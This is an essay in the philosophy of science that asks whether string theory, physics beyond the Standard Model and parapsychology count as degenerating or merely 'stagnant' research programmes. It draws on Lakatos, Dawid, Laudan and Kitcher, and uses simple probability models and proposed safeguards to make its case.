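Philosophers who apply Lakatos to string theory agree that it is not progressive but disagree about what to call it. In 2007, Cartwright and Frigg judged programmes by virtues including novel predictions, new technologies, consistency, simplicity, and explanatory and unifying power. They found some progress in unifying power, because string theory requires that gravity exist, and in explanatory power, because physicists have used its mathematics to study a hot fluid of quarks. They found little progress on the other virtues and called the theory "not yet progressive". They contrasted it with Maxwell's unification of electricity and magnetism, which they said succeeded in every respect and led to the discovery of radio waves.

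Johansson and Matsubara point out that this list is Cartwright and Frigg's own, not Lakatos's. Cartwright and Frigg also appeal to Lakatos's advice to be lenient with budding programmes, but string theory was more than thirty years old when they wrote.

Johansson and Matsubara are harsher, though not quite consistent. They first say that Lakatos's distinction cannot be applied to string theory, because there have been no empirical tests, and then that the theory is degenerating by his criterion. They base the second verdict on how some theorists responded to the failure to derive the known values of the constants of nature. These theorists proposed that every solution of the theory describes a real universe and that we live in one of the few where life is possible. Johansson and Matsubara see no basis for this multiverse in the programme's hard core, and think that the mismatch with known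 facts was driving changes to the theory. But they add that no progressive rival exists, so Lakatos's standard gives physicists no reason to abandon string theory.

*Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* (2019) similarly describes the multiverse as an auxiliary hypothesis that physicists use to excuse a lack of empirical success, but does not judge the programmes using it to be degenerating. That caution seems right for string theory as a whole. The move to a multiverse is a sign of trouble in the attempt to derive the physical constants, but it has little to do with whether strings give a consistent quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has tested.

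In *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory* (2010), the philosopher Dean Rickles argues that Lakatos's standard is too restrictive if almost all research on quantum gravity counts as degenerating under it, including work that has led to new mathematics. String theory has produced important results in mathematics. In 1991, for example, physicists used mirror symmetry, a relation between pairs of curled-up spaces, to predict that a certain space contains 317,206,375 curves of one kind. Two mathematicians had calculated a different number, but they found an error in their computer program and then confirmed the physicists' figure.

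That was a novel prediction in any ordinary sense, but it was about geometry. Johansson and Matsubara reply that such successes in pure mathematics justify further mathematical work but provide no evidence about whether particles are strings.

### Dawid's three arguments

Richard Dawid, the philosopher of physics whom Branahl cites on waiting times, argues that physicists can have good reasons to trust a theory before anyone tests it. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) he gives three:

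- **No alternatives.** Physicists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one. This suggests that few exist.
- **Success of similar theories.** Earlier theories in the same field that looked equally promising before anyone tested them often turned out to be right. The Standard Model is his main example, since physicists trusted it long before they found the Higgs boson.
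- **Unexpected connections.** A theory that physicists developed to solve one problem turns out to solve others too. String theorists were not looking for gravity when they found it in their equations.

Dawid uses the three arguments together because each is weak alone. He claims only that they can make a theory more probable, not that they can establish it as experiments do.

A small model shows how the first argument works. Suppose that either one theory or ten could solve a problem, that both cases are equally likely, and that exactly one of the possible theories is true. A physicist who has found one of them should give it a 55 per cent probability of being true. Now suppose that physicists search for decades, with a 10 per cent chance of finding each of the other theories if they exist, and find none. The probability rises to about 75 per cent. But if the problem is so hard that they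 had only a 1 per cent chance of finding each one, it rises to about 57 per cent.

The argument therefore depends on how good physicists are at finding alternatives, which they cannot know directly. Smolin has complained that string theorists hold most of the important posts and that other approaches get too little support. If he is right, the lack of alternatives may only mean that few people looked. Moreover, loop quantum gravity is an alternative unless one requires a theory to unify all the forces. The model also assumes that one of the possible theories is true, but the true theory may be of a kind that nobody has imagined.

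The second argument is meant to address this weakness, since a good record would show that physicists in the field usually find the right theory. But the record depends on which theories are counted. The Higgs boson supports Dawid, while low-energy supersymmetry, which Falkowski remembers as "almost a fact" for many researchers when he was a student, counts against him. The vortex atom theory is a reason for caution about the third argument, because it also seemed to explain several unrelated facts and was wrong.

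Rovelli has objected that the word "confirmation" blurs the difference between a promising theory and a reliable one. Branahl also does not think that Dawid's arguments can replace experiments, and says that a programme supported only by such arguments cannot count as progressive. He does use one of them, since his criterion of singularity closely resembles the argument from no alternatives. That criterion can help show that no better programme has overtaken a stalled one, but not that the stalled one is sound.

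### Where one programme ends and another begins

The table gives the most plausible verdict for each part of the two fields, since no single verdict fits the whole of either. The verdicts use Branahl's criteria and the weaker reading of singularity.

| Part | State of the evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Supersymmetry as a natural solution to the hierarchy problem | Tested at the LHC without success; theorists raised the masses | Degenerating |
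| The simplest grand unified theory | Experimenters did not see the proton decays it predicted | Degenerating |
| Particles near the unification energy | No collider can produce them | Stagnant |
| The hierarchy and strong CP problems | Physicists disagree about whether there is anything to explain | Undecided |
| Dark matter as a new particle | The solution may belong to a theory of gravity | Undecided |
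| Quantum gravity that breaks Lorentz invariance at the Planck scale | Light from distant bursts showed no sign of it | Degenerating |
| String theory as a way to derive the constants of nature | Theorists failed to derive them, and some turned to a multiverse | Degenerating |
| String theory as a quantum theory of gravity | Nobody has tested what is specific to it | Stagnant, if its predictions are definite enough |
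| Loop quantum gravity | Nobody has tested what is specific to it | Stagnant, if its predictions are definite enough |

The condition in the last two rows matters because an outside obstacle can block a test only if the theory makes that test possible. Loop theorists predict that areas come in steps but leave the size of the steps open. String theorists have so many solutions that it is hard to say which observations would contradict them all, however large the accelerator. If no observation could contradict them all, the obstacle lies in the theory.

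Several of these verdicts depend on how one draws the boundaries of a programme. Branahl includes the Standard Model in the hard core of the programme that tries to go beyond it. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 then counts as a confirmed novel fact for that programme, and too little time may have passed since for it to be stagnant. If one leaves the Standard Model out, the wait for a confirmed novel fact goes back to the 1970s, but the remaining theories have much less in common.

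Branahl also puts the principle of naturalness in the hard core. If it belongs there, the LHC's results are a serious problem for the whole programme because they undermine one of its central claims. If naturalness is only a guide to which theories to try first, and so part of the positive heuristic, physicists can drop it and keep the rest of the programme.

Lakatos's definition limits what can count as a single programme, because the theories in a programme must share a hard core and a positive heuristic. By that test, string theory and loop quantum gravity are two programmes, and "physics beyond the Standard Model" is probably several. But the test does not settle every case. Supersymmetry is a programme of its own for those who search for superpartners, part of the hard core for string theorists, and one option among many for those who work on dark matter.

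The choice of boundary is most suspect when somebody makes it after the results are in. A physicist who called low-energy supersymmetry a central prediction in 2005 and a side branch in 2020 has removed a failure from the programme's record without accounting for it. Historians can check for this by reading what the programme's leading members said before the LHC began taking data. Most of them said that the LHC would probably find supersymmetry.

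## Whether the category would protect unproductive work

Someone who redraws a programme's boundaries after the results are in can keep a failure off its record. A third category might offer another way to do this, because people could call a failing programme stagnant and blame an obstacle. Nobody seems to have put this objection to Branahl in print. It runs:

1. Members of a programme without results would rather call it stagnant than degenerating.
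2. Whether a programme meets the criteria for stagnation depends largely on its members' own judgement.
3. A programme can remain stagnant indefinitely.
4. So the members of almost any failing programme can excuse its failure by calling it stagnant, for as long as they like.

Feyerabend made the complaint about indefinite waiting against Lakatos. The rest of the argument has no particular author.

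### How much the insiders decide

Branahl comes close to granting that a programme's members would prefer the new word, which he calls a "linguistic empowerment" for researchers who admit that their field is not making empirical progress. But that preference alone is not a sign of abuse, because the word would be as useful to honest researchers whose instruments are too weak as to people who need an excuse.

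The claim about members' judgement needs checking criterion by criterion. The middle column of the table follows Branahl's wording.

| Criterion | Whose judgement decides | What an outsider could check instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pure theorizing | The programme's representatives, once they see the lack of success as a sign of crisis | When observers last confirmed a novel prediction |
| Singularity | Most people in the discipline | Whether a rival has confirmed novel predictions |
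| Benign epistemic limits | Specialists, with philosophers helping to look for pseudo-problems | How large the predicted effect is, and what the best instruments can detect |
| Scientific value | The people who fund, support or join the programme | Whether the answer would matter to anyone outside it |

The objection is right about the wording, but outsiders could check most of this. The first criterion also has an odd result if a programme stops being progressive only when its own representatives see a crisis, because overconfident members could then keep their programme classed as progressive for longer than candid ones would. In the 1880s MacAlister still called the vortex theory an infant, so by this rule it might have counted as progressive then.

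Calling a programme "stagnant" excuses only a lack of tests, so the conclusion that members could excuse almost any failure is too strong. If experimenters have refuted a prediction, its defenders can use the label only after revising the prediction so that experiments cannot test it, and readers can detect that revision.

### Support as a reason for more support

Branahl's signs of scientific value include strong social support, ample funding and many active young researchers. He also says that a diagnosis of stagnation helps to justify keeping important topics going and "occasionally providing additional support". Past support therefore helps a programme to qualify as stagnant, which in turn helps it to get more support.

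An extreme case shows the problem. Let *V*ₜ be 1 if a programme counts as valuable in year *t*, and 0 if it does not. Suppose that it counts as valuable only if funders paid for it the year before, and that they pay for whatever counts as valuable and nothing else. Then

*V*ₜ = *V*ₜ₋₁ = … = *V*₀

The programme keeps whatever status it had at the start, and nothing that anyone finds out about it makes a difference.

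Real funding decisions are less mechanical, but Branahl's main example is somewhat similar. He counts the 20 billion dollars envisaged for the Future Circular Collider as one sign that physics beyond the Standard Model has scientific value. Nobody has spent that money yet. If CERN's member states built the collider partly because they considered the programme valuable and merely stagnant, the planned spending would have helped to justify itself.

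Funding can still be evidence of merit if referees approve a proposal after studying its content. It is much weaker evidence if they rely on the programme's reputation, and it adds no new evidence if they rely on the label "stagnant".

Branahl's other signs of value, such as addressing fundamental questions, do not depend on funding. But a bad programme can address an important question as easily as a good one can. Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortex rings, for example, was an attempt to explain what matter is made of.

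Anta reads the same figures differently. His account of intellectual inflation groups growth in funding and in the number of researchers with growth in the number of papers, and all three can come from institutions and careers that reward output. One could therefore cite a large budget and many young researchers either as Branahl's sign of value or as Anta's first symptom of inflation, and someone has to read the work to decide between them.

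### Criteria that opposite conditions can meet

Branahl's later additions make the criteria still easier to meet, because they allow a stagnant programme to have no rivals or too many, and to be generously supported or unjustly neglected. Even a programme with alternatives can count as stagnant if its problem might belong to another stagnant programme, as dark matter might belong to the theory of gravity.

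Each addition has a reason behind it. If nobody can evaluate the rivals, for example, none of them has yet shown itself to be better. The trouble is that a criterion helps to identify sound programmes only if they meet it more often than faulty ones do. Suppose that 60 per cent of sound stalled programmes have strong support, and 30 per cent of faulty ones. If a programme had an even chance of being sound, learning that it has strong support raises the chance to 67 per cent. Now let neglected programmes qualify as well, and suppose that this admits another 30 per cent of the sound ones and another 50 per cent of the faulty ones. The chance that a qualifying programme is sound is then

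0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

so the criterion has become almost useless. These numbers are invented, but faulty programmes probably do suffer neglect more often than sound ones, since neglect is what they deserve.

Branahl tries to prevent this by requiring that the neglect be unjustified. But knowing that neglect is unjustified depends on already knowing that the programme deserves attention, which the criterion was supposed to establish.

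His closing question, whether thousands of physicists can all be wrong, has a similar weakness. They did not reach their opinions independently. People who doubt a programme tend not to join it, and those who lose faith tend to leave. If a thousand people enter a field and six hundred leave because they think it hopeless, everyone surveyed among the remaining four hundred will think it promising.

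Branahl adds that these physicists are doing the opposite of people in a degenerating programme, because they "carry on". But he had earlier said that small groups carry on in degenerating programmes too, and Lakatos expressly allowed them to.

### The replies

The best reply to the objection is that a programme must meet all four criteria. A programme with money and prestige still does not qualify unless an outside obstacle prevents tests. If each criterion wrongly admitted half of all faulty programmes, and the mistakes were independent, only one faulty programme in sixteen would meet all four. The strength of this reply therefore depends on how independent the people applying the criteria are. If the same insiders made all four judgements, their mistakes would tend to fall on the same programmes, and as many as half of the faulty programmes might qualify.

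Branahl also requires people to look for pseudo-problems before calling a programme stagnant. He says that the third option "ensures" that they have examined the programme thoroughly for signs of degeneration. No category can ensure that, but he does some of the examining himself when he sets aside the excluded versions of supersymmetry and questions the hierarchy problem. He also says that physics beyond the Standard Model may have to shed its degenerating parts before anyone can declare it stagnant. He therefore withholds the label from large, well-funded parts of a field he wants to defend, which is good evidence that "stagnant" need not excuse all unproductive work.

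He also treats the label as provisional, which helps if something prompts people to reconsider it. It would help more if he claimed less for the label. He calls a stagnant programme neutral and impossible to evaluate, but he also writes that meeting the criteria confirms to its researchers "a sound and inherently promising methodology". These claims conflict, because confirming that a programme is promising means evaluating it. The neutral claim is much harder to abuse, because learning only that a programme is untested gives people no reason to favour it.

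People can misuse harsh labels as well. Monton (2013), in *Pseudoscience*, recalls that critics once dismissed the claim that rocks sometimes fall from the sky as pseudoscience, before others established that meteorites are real. He also cites the historian Michael Gordin, who argues that scientists use the word only when they feel threatened. Even Lakatos had an interest in the matter, since he wanted a standard that would classify Soviet Marxism as non-scientific, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

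Rivals competing for the same grants have as much reason to call a programme "degenerating" as its members have to call it "stagnant". Rejecting the third category would leave these motives in place and give the rivals an advantage. The objection is therefore a better argument for controlling how people use the category than for rejecting it.

Arguments about labels can also displace arguments about evidence. Monton imagines a scientist, Alice, who says she has achieved cold fusion, and a critic, Bob, who calls her work pseudoscience. Debating what "pseudoscience" means, instead of whether her evidence supports her claim, would settle nothing about fusion. The members and critics of a stalled programme could likewise waste years arguing about whether it counts as stagnant.

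### Could a pseudoscience qualify?

Branahl claims in a footnote that pseudoscience can never be stagnant. If "pseudoscience" just means work that fails through its own faults, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help anyone recognise a case. Testing it requires an independent account of pseudoscience.

The philosopher Paul Thagard (1978), in *Why Astrology is a Pseudoscience*, proposed one that combines logical features with social and historical ones. On his account a theory is pseudoscientific if and only if two things are true:

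- it has been less progressive than alternative theories for a long time, and many of its problems remain unsolved;
- its practitioners make little attempt to solve those problems or to compare the theory with others, and are selective about the evidence they consider.

Thagard argued that astrology meets both conditions. Its explanatory power had not grown since Ptolemy wrote about it in the second century, and psychologists had been developing other accounts of personality since the nineteenth.

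Astrology fails Branahl's test too, because nothing prevents anyone from checking it. In 1985 the physicist Shawn Carlson published an experiment in which astrologers received a person's birth chart and had to pick that person's psychological profile out of three. They had expected to be right at least half the time, but were right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. *A Hero of Critical Thinking You've Probably Never Heard Of* (2024), a post on the blogs of the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), describes a more recent test. A hundred astrologers, from novices to experts, helped design it and so accepted that its results would be informative, but they failed as well.

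By Thagard's definition, every pseudoscience has more progressive rivals, so it will normally fail Branahl's criterion of singularity regardless of what is preventing tests. On this definition, Branahl's conclusion is probably right, but not for the reason he gives.

However, the definition does not cover a theory without rivals. Believers in biorhythms held that a person's physical, emotional and intellectual powers rise and fall in cycles of 23, 28 and 33 days from birth. Thagard accepted that he could not call this a pseudoscience, because no alternative theory gave a more detailed account of such cycles. Monton thinks the evidence against biorhythms, and the way believers treat that evidence, are reason enough to call the theory a pseudoscience. Branahl's criterion of benign epistemic limits handles the case better than Thagard's definition. Anyone with people's birth dates and a record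 of their accidents or exam results can test the theory, so its failure cannot be blamed on an outside obstacle.

Monton's second objection applies to both accounts. Imagine a theory with many unsolved problems and more progressive rivals. Nine tenths of its practitioners work hard on the problems, and one tenth are lazy and biased. A murderer then kills all the hard workers at a conference. By Thagard's definition, the murders turn the theory into a pseudoscience. Branahl's criterion of scientific value has the same defect, since a programme can lose its status when people leave it. Thagard later became less strict. *Paul Thagard's Demarcation Criteria* recounts that, ten years after giving his definition, he proposed a list of features that pseudosciences usually have.

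Parapsychology is a harder case than astrology. Parapsychologists study supposed abilities such as telepathy, which they call "psi", and they can point to obstacles of a kind that Branahl accepts. Watt (2012), in *Parapsychology*, says there are probably fewer than a hundred active psi researchers worldwide, many of whom also work on other questions. At the field's main conference in 2008, only 10 of the 22 full papers presented new data on whether psi exists. Researchers at universities also have heavy teaching loads. Watt, a former president of the Parapsychological Association, describes a "Catch-22" in which the field is unlikely to attract more money without persuasive evidence and can hardly find such evidence without more money.

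A parapsychologist could cite the lack of money as a benign limit and call the neglect of the field unjust. That would be a serious case for calling parapsychology stagnant, and Branahl does not answer it in the footnote. Assessing the case requires asking whether the shortage of money and staff really prevents a test.

It does not. In the best-known kind of experiment, called the ganzfeld, a person relaxes in mild sensory deprivation while someone elsewhere looks at a picture, and then tries to pick out that picture from a set of four. Guessing gives 25 per cent correct answers, and parapsychologists have reported about 32 per cent. The number of sessions needed to detect a difference of that size is roughly

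*n* = [(1.64 × √(0.25 × 0.75) + 0.84 × √(0.32 × 0.68)) / 0.07]² ≈ 250

The figure 1.64 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. A small laboratory could run 250 sessions in a year or two, and parapsychologists have run thousands. They disagree with their critics about what the results show, but they can already test their claim, so the field is not stagnant by Branahl's criteria.

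Some parapsychologists hold that psi does not appear in controlled experiments as a steady, repeatable effect. If they mean that no controlled experiment could ever reveal it, the obstacle comes from their own theory. But Watt reports that some of them make testable predictions. They propose measuring many psychological and physical variables at once and counting the correlations. The exact pattern should change between experiments, but the number and strength of the correlations should not. If the theory predicts this, experimenters can test it, and again there is no outside obstacle.

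Whether parapsychology is a pseudoscience by Thagard's definition is less clear, because many of its practitioners have tried hard to improve their tests. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, point out that parapsychologists had an early form of the registered report, in which researchers submit their plan to a journal before collecting data, long before mainstream psychologists did. Sommer (2014) reviewed what philosophers trying to separate science from pseudoscience have said about parapsychology, and found that they tended to ignore basic primary sources and rely on poor popular accounts. So one can deny that parapsychology is stagnant using only the calculation about the obstacle, without deciding whether it is a pseudoscience.

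### Safeguards and what they would cost

Based on that calculation, a first safeguard would be to require anyone who calls a programme stagnant to name the obstacle and say what would remove it, with figures where possible. Physicists looking for particles near the unification energy can already do this. A parapsychologist who blamed lack of money would have to explain why they could not afford 250 sessions.

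Sound programmes whose obstacle nobody yet understands, such as the kinetic theory in the 1890s, would lose the protection of the label, perhaps when they most needed it. This seems acceptable, because the accurate description of them at the time was that nobody knew why they had stopped.

A programme's theorists could also publish dated predictions, with the expected size of each effect and the results that would count against them. Readers could then see whether the theorists scale back their predictions as instruments improve, and the programme would have the honest public record that Lakatos demanded. Wiseman and Watt note that parapsychologists' early registered reports contained fewer significant results than ordinary articles did, which suggests that such commitments matter. The difference may have other causes, but one would expect it if committing beforehand leaves researchers less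 room to choose a flattering analysis.

Requiring theorists to register their predictions would take away some of their freedom. They often discover what a theory implies only by working on it, and under a strict rule they would be penalized for correcting an honest mistake. It would be fairer to let them revise a prediction as long as the old version stays visible. The record would also have to include every prediction, or a large field could register thousands of incompatible ones and advertise whichever came true. Some theorists, including many string theorists, have no definite predictions to register, and they would have to admit that under the rule.

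Assessment by outsiders would most directly address the worry that members judge their own case. But outsiders may know too little, as Sommer's complaint about philosophers shows, and those who know enough often work on a rival programme and want the same money. One remedy is for critics and members to work together. Watt praises critics who studied the parapsychological literature closely and collected data jointly with believers, for instance on whether an experimenter's own belief in psi affects the results. Joint work also makes it harder for people to dismiss a result as biased, because they have already agreed that the test was fair, as the astrologers who helped to design their own test had. But joint work is slow, and good critics have their own research to do.

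Finally, the label could lapse on a fixed date unless a review renewed it. Unlike the deadline that Feyerabend attacked, this would not force a programme to close. Its researchers would only have to make their case again. The date could depend on an event, such as the completion of a new detector, instead of a round number of years.

Reviewers would sometimes pass faulty programmes and condemn sound ones, and these mistakes would accumulate over repeated reviews. If each review had a 30 per cent chance of exposing a faulty programme and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly condemning a sound one, then after five reviews about 17 per cent of the faulty programmes would still have the label, and 23 per cent of the sound ones would have lost it. More frequent reviews would remove faulty programmes sooner but harm more of the sound ones. They would also tempt researchers to promise quick results in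 fields where an instrument takes twenty years to build.

These safeguards take people and money. Particle physics has thousands of researchers and could spare a few to keep a register and answer reviewers, but a field of a hundred part-time researchers would lose a noticeable share of its working time to the same tasks. Unless funders paid for the reviews separately, the safeguards would favour large programmes, which already have the advantage under Branahl's criterion of scientific value.

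## Deciding what to pursue without a third category

Funders would need these safeguards only because the label "stagnant" might influence what they fund. They could do without this neutral label by judging a programme's record and asking separately whether it is worth further work. A programme with no successes could then still deserve support. Philosophers had worked out much of this approach decades before Branahl wrote.

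### Accepting a theory and working on it

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, distinguished acceptance from pursuit in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Scientists accept a theory when they treat it as if it were true, and pursue it when they work on it, for instance by making it more precise, applying it to new cases or devising tests. Laudan noticed that scientists often pursue theories that are much less credible than their rivals. A scientist can work on two theories that contradict each other, though it would be odd to accept both.

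The distinction helps with what Laudan and Rachel Laudan later called the problem of innovation. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026) treats this problem as a central challenge for any account of how science progresses. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could ever gain enough support to compete with it. Demanding less evidence for pursuit than for acceptance would not solve the problem, because the established theory would still have the most support and, as *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) points out, scientists would always pursue the best-developed theory. Scientists therefore need separate reasons for pursuing a theory, beyond those for accepting it.

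A theory can also be acceptable without being worth pursuing. Fischer takes an example from the philosopher Thomas Nickles. David Hilbert's work on invariants, a topic in algebra, ended a research programme, whereas James Watson and Francis Crick's discovery of the structure of DNA opened a new field. Branahl calls a finished programme closed and places it outside his three categories. Someone who asks Laudan's two questions can say that scientists accept the programme's theories but have nothing left to do in it.

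### Progress as a rate

Laudan judged research traditions, which are roughly Lakatos's programmes, by the problems they solve. He held that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the largest number of important problems, but can rationally pursue the one solving them fastest. Suppose an established tradition has solved 200 problems in a century but only two in the past decade, while a new one has solved twelve, ten of them in the past decade. On this view, scientists should accept the established tradition but may rationally work on the new one.

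Laudan's own example is John Dalton's theory of atoms. Chemists already had the theory of elective affinities, according to which elements combine more readily with some elements than with others. That theory had a century of support, while Dalton's faced serious problems. But Dalton predicted that elements combine in fixed ratios, and this gave chemists a long series of atomic weights to determine.

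On Laudan's scale, a standstill is a rate of progress of zero, so it needs no category of its own. He also counts solving conceptual problems, such as a contradiction between two theories, as progress. Theorists can therefore make progress without any experiments, which Lakatos's standard does not allow.

The rule has well-known weaknesses. Von Eckardt criticised it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), with cognitive science as the main case. Fischer points out that a new theory has no record from which to calculate a rate, so the rule cannot explain why the first scientists took it up. Past rates may also not continue, and the result depends on the period chosen. Particle physics has a low rate if one starts counting after the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, but a very high one over the past century. Fischer adds that the poor recent record is not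 enough reason to refuse physicists a new collider, since nobody knows whether the trend would continue at energies not yet reached.

Laudan's scale also shares a defect with Lakatos's, since refuted and untested programmes both score zero for empirical success. One could try to fix this by dividing a programme's successes by the number of serious tests it has faced instead of by years. A programme that has failed all ten of its tests would then score 0/10, or zero, but an untested one would score 0/0, which is undefined. This is probably the best way to interpret Branahl's remark that stagnant programmes cannot be evaluated, since the programmes he wants to put in his third category would have no score on this scale.

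### Judging a programme by its plans

In 1978 Peter Urbach, who had compared the two programmes on IQ in 1974, proposed another measure, a programme's "objective promise", which depends on how much guidance its positive heuristic still offers. One can judge this before any results are in. Newton's programme, for instance, had a great deal of promise even when his model had only one point-like planet, because he knew how he would improve it. Bohr's programme had little promise by the end, when its theorists were altering formulas to fit each new measurement.

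Urbach's measure suits stalled programmes well because it does not depend on experiments. But researchers can follow a definite plan and still make no progress, as Prout's followers found when they kept purifying their samples.

Ernan McMullin had made a related distinction in 1976 between a theory's proven fertility and its untested fertility. He observed that the untested content that gives a theory great potential for new research may also leave it poorly supported. In 1992 Laurie Anne Whitt combined the two kinds of evidence, counting in a theory's favour both its past growth and the analogies and experimental strategies it gives scientists. Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system was a good analogy by her criteria because physicists understood the solar system well, it was clear which part of the atom corresponded to the sun, and much about the atom remained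 to be worked out. An analogy stops being a reason for further work once scientists have exhausted it.

People who agree that promise matters may still disagree about how promising a programme is. Camilleri and Ritson (2015), in *The role of heuristic appraisal in conflicting assessments of string theory*, examined how physicists argue about string theory. They think much of the argument concerns whether the theory's achievements show that it is on the right track, so the common explanation, that the two sides have different attitudes to the lack of testable predictions, is too simple. Defenders list problems they say string theorists have solved, and critics deny that some of these have been solved.

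Ritson (2021), in *Constraints and Divergent Assessments of Fertility in Non-empirical Physics*, traces the conflict to constraints that physicists place on a theory. One is background independence, the requirement that a theory not take the shape of space and time as given. Loop theorists regard this as essential to any theory of quantum gravity, while string theorists usually start from a given space and hope to remove the assumption later. A physicist's view of this requirement can therefore decide whether string theory looks promising, so "objective promise" is at best objective among people who already agree on what a solution must look like.

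### Recent criteria and their critics

Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer proposed in 2014 that a theory is worth pursuing if it could become coherent. They compare such a theory to a sketch that is not yet as good as a finished painting but may already look likely to surpass it. Their criteria are the theory's potential for consistency, for explanatory power, and for connecting many claims with one another. They also require a plan for dealing with its present problems. Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents drift did well by these criteria in the early twentieth century. It could explain with a single claim why coastlines match and why similar fossils occur on different continents, though nobody knew of a force strong enough to move a continent.

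Coherence can mislead when two ideas support each other but nothing else supports either. Fischer's example is naturalness and supersymmetry, which seemed to support each other, but the LHC found no superpartners.

Will Fleisher (2022) asked what kind of reason a reason for pursuit is. He calls such reasons "inquisitive", because they concern successful inquiry and need not make the theory any more likely to be true. Testability is one of them. A theory is no more probable for being easy to test, but working on it is more likely to teach us something. (Fleisher excludes reasons that help in the wrong way. A scientist who works better near a good sandwich shop has no inquisitive reason to prefer the theory studied in the laboratory next door to it.)

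If Fleisher is right, scientists have less reason to spend their careers on a programme when an outside obstacle keeps them from testing its theory, even though the obstacle does not count against the theory itself. Branahl's neutral label obscures this reason against pursuing the programme.

Other philosophers give more weight to explanation. According to the theory of cosmic inflation, the universe expanded enormously in the first fraction of a second, which would explain why widely separated parts of the sky have nearly the same temperature. William Wolf and Patrick Duerr argue in *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (2023) that the quality of such explanations can justify working on a theory without making the theory likely to be true.

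Fischer cites an argument that particle physicists' demand for testable models has led them away from beautiful, general theories towards complex, narrow and ad hoc ones. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* defends the view that a model can be pursued even if it disagrees with the evidence or is internally inconsistent. A run of ad hoc models would be a sign of degeneration by Lakatos's standard, but the models may still be worth a physicist's time as a way of deciding which measurements to make next.

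In 2026 William Penn and Arica Bauer proposed a new criterion, how well a programme responds to new developments. It would again favour programmes that receive new data. Fischer thinks the whole literature has neglected experiments. A theory's promise depends on whether anyone can build an instrument to test it, and one instrument may serve several theories, so the instrument's value is not simply the value of any one theory.

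Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, offer a framework for comparing such proposals. They take up an idea of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that scientists should choose hypotheses for testing as one chooses investments. In the simplest form,

worth of a project = expected gain in knowledge − cost

The expected gain from a project depends on what it might reveal and how likely each result is. Sometimes every likely result is valuable. Before 2012, physicists expected to learn a great deal from the LHC whether it found the Higgs boson or ruled it out, so a physicist could support the experiment without believing that the particle existed.

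Gains in knowledge cannot be measured exactly, and Duerr and Fischer do not claim that they can. In their version, competent scientists weigh a theory's likely virtues, such as explanatory power and coherence, and try to be consistent with their judgements in other cases. Duerr and Fischer also reject Dawid's view that a judgement of promise is a weak form of confirmation. On their view, Dawid's three arguments could be reasons to work on string theory without being reasons to believe it.

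Jamie Shaw (2022) doubts that anyone can make such judgements about basic research. He argues that where research has no practical deadline, we may treat all proposals as equally likely to succeed, so the choice between them is a matter of taste. He cites studies that compare reviewers' scores with how the work turned out. The scores predict success to some degree for up to about five years, but not beyond.

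Fischer replies that basic research has deadlines too. If CERN builds no successor to the LHC, young particle physicists will have no experiments to train on, and a field that loses its skills may not recover them. This is a good reason not to delay every large project, but it doesn't show that reviewers can tell which projects will succeed. Shaw's evidence is most awkward for programmes that have to wait decades for a test, since reviewers would have to look furthest ahead to judge them.

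### Why some people should work on a weak programme

A community may have good reason to support a programme that most of its members think will fail. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, recalls that a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing Wegener's theory in the 1920s and 1930s, when the arguments against it seemed decisive. Du Toit may have been unreasonable to continue, but geology benefited from his work.

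Kitcher thinks Laudan's distinction does not explain this by itself. A scientist who wants the truth, and considers only her own work, should pursue the theory she believes, because working on a false one is likely to lead to more falsehoods. Working on a theory she thinks inferior is rational only when she considers what her colleagues are doing.

He illustrates the point with chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule and can choose between two methods. If *n* chemists use a method, its chance of success is

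*p*(1 − *e*⁻ᵏⁿ)

where *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Each new chemist adds less than the one before. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed, so their chances can be added.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2 and *p* is 60 per cent for the better method. If everyone uses that method, the chance of finding the structure is 59 per cent. The table shows what happens when some use the weaker method.

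| *p* for the weaker method | Best division of the 20 chemists | Chance of success | Division if each chemist wants a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12 and 8 | 79% | 15 and 5 |
| 10% | 14 and 6 | 63% | 20 and 0 |
| 1% | 20 and 0 | 59% | 20 and 0 |

With these numbers, keeping at least one person on the weaker method is worthwhile unless that method is about 45 times less promising than the better one.

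The last column concerns motives. Kitcher points out that chemists who want only the truth might all choose the better method, whereas chemists who want a prize have a reason to join the smaller group, where fewer people would share the credit. In the first row, ambition divides the chemists fairly well, with a 76 per cent chance of success. In the second row, even ambitious chemists all choose the better method because the weaker one is too unpromising. The community would gain if six people used the weaker method, but funders would have to pay them to do so.

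Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is and how many colleagues are using it, which real scientists seldom do. In *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg summarises his and Ryan Muldoon's finding that Kitcher's model and a similar one by Michael Strevens behave quite differently when two of their main assumptions are slightly weakened. The model gives a reason to divide the work, but it isn't a reliable way to calculate how many people a real programme needs.

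In 2010 Kevin Zollman published models in which scientists have to discover how good each method is. One of his examples is research on the cause of stomach ulcers. A 1954 study of biopsies from more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea about thirty years later and received a Nobel Prize for their work in 2005.

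Each scientist in Zollman's simulations begins with random opinions about two methods, one of which works 50 per cent of the time and the other 49.9 per cent. In every round, the scientists choose the method they currently think is better, try it a thousand times, and learn their own results and those of their neighbours. After 10,000 rounds, everyone had settled on the better method more often in groups where each scientist saw the results of only two neighbours than in groups where everyone saw all the results. In a fully connected group, a run of bad luck could lead everyone to abandon the better method at once, and then nobody produced the results that would have corrected the mistake.

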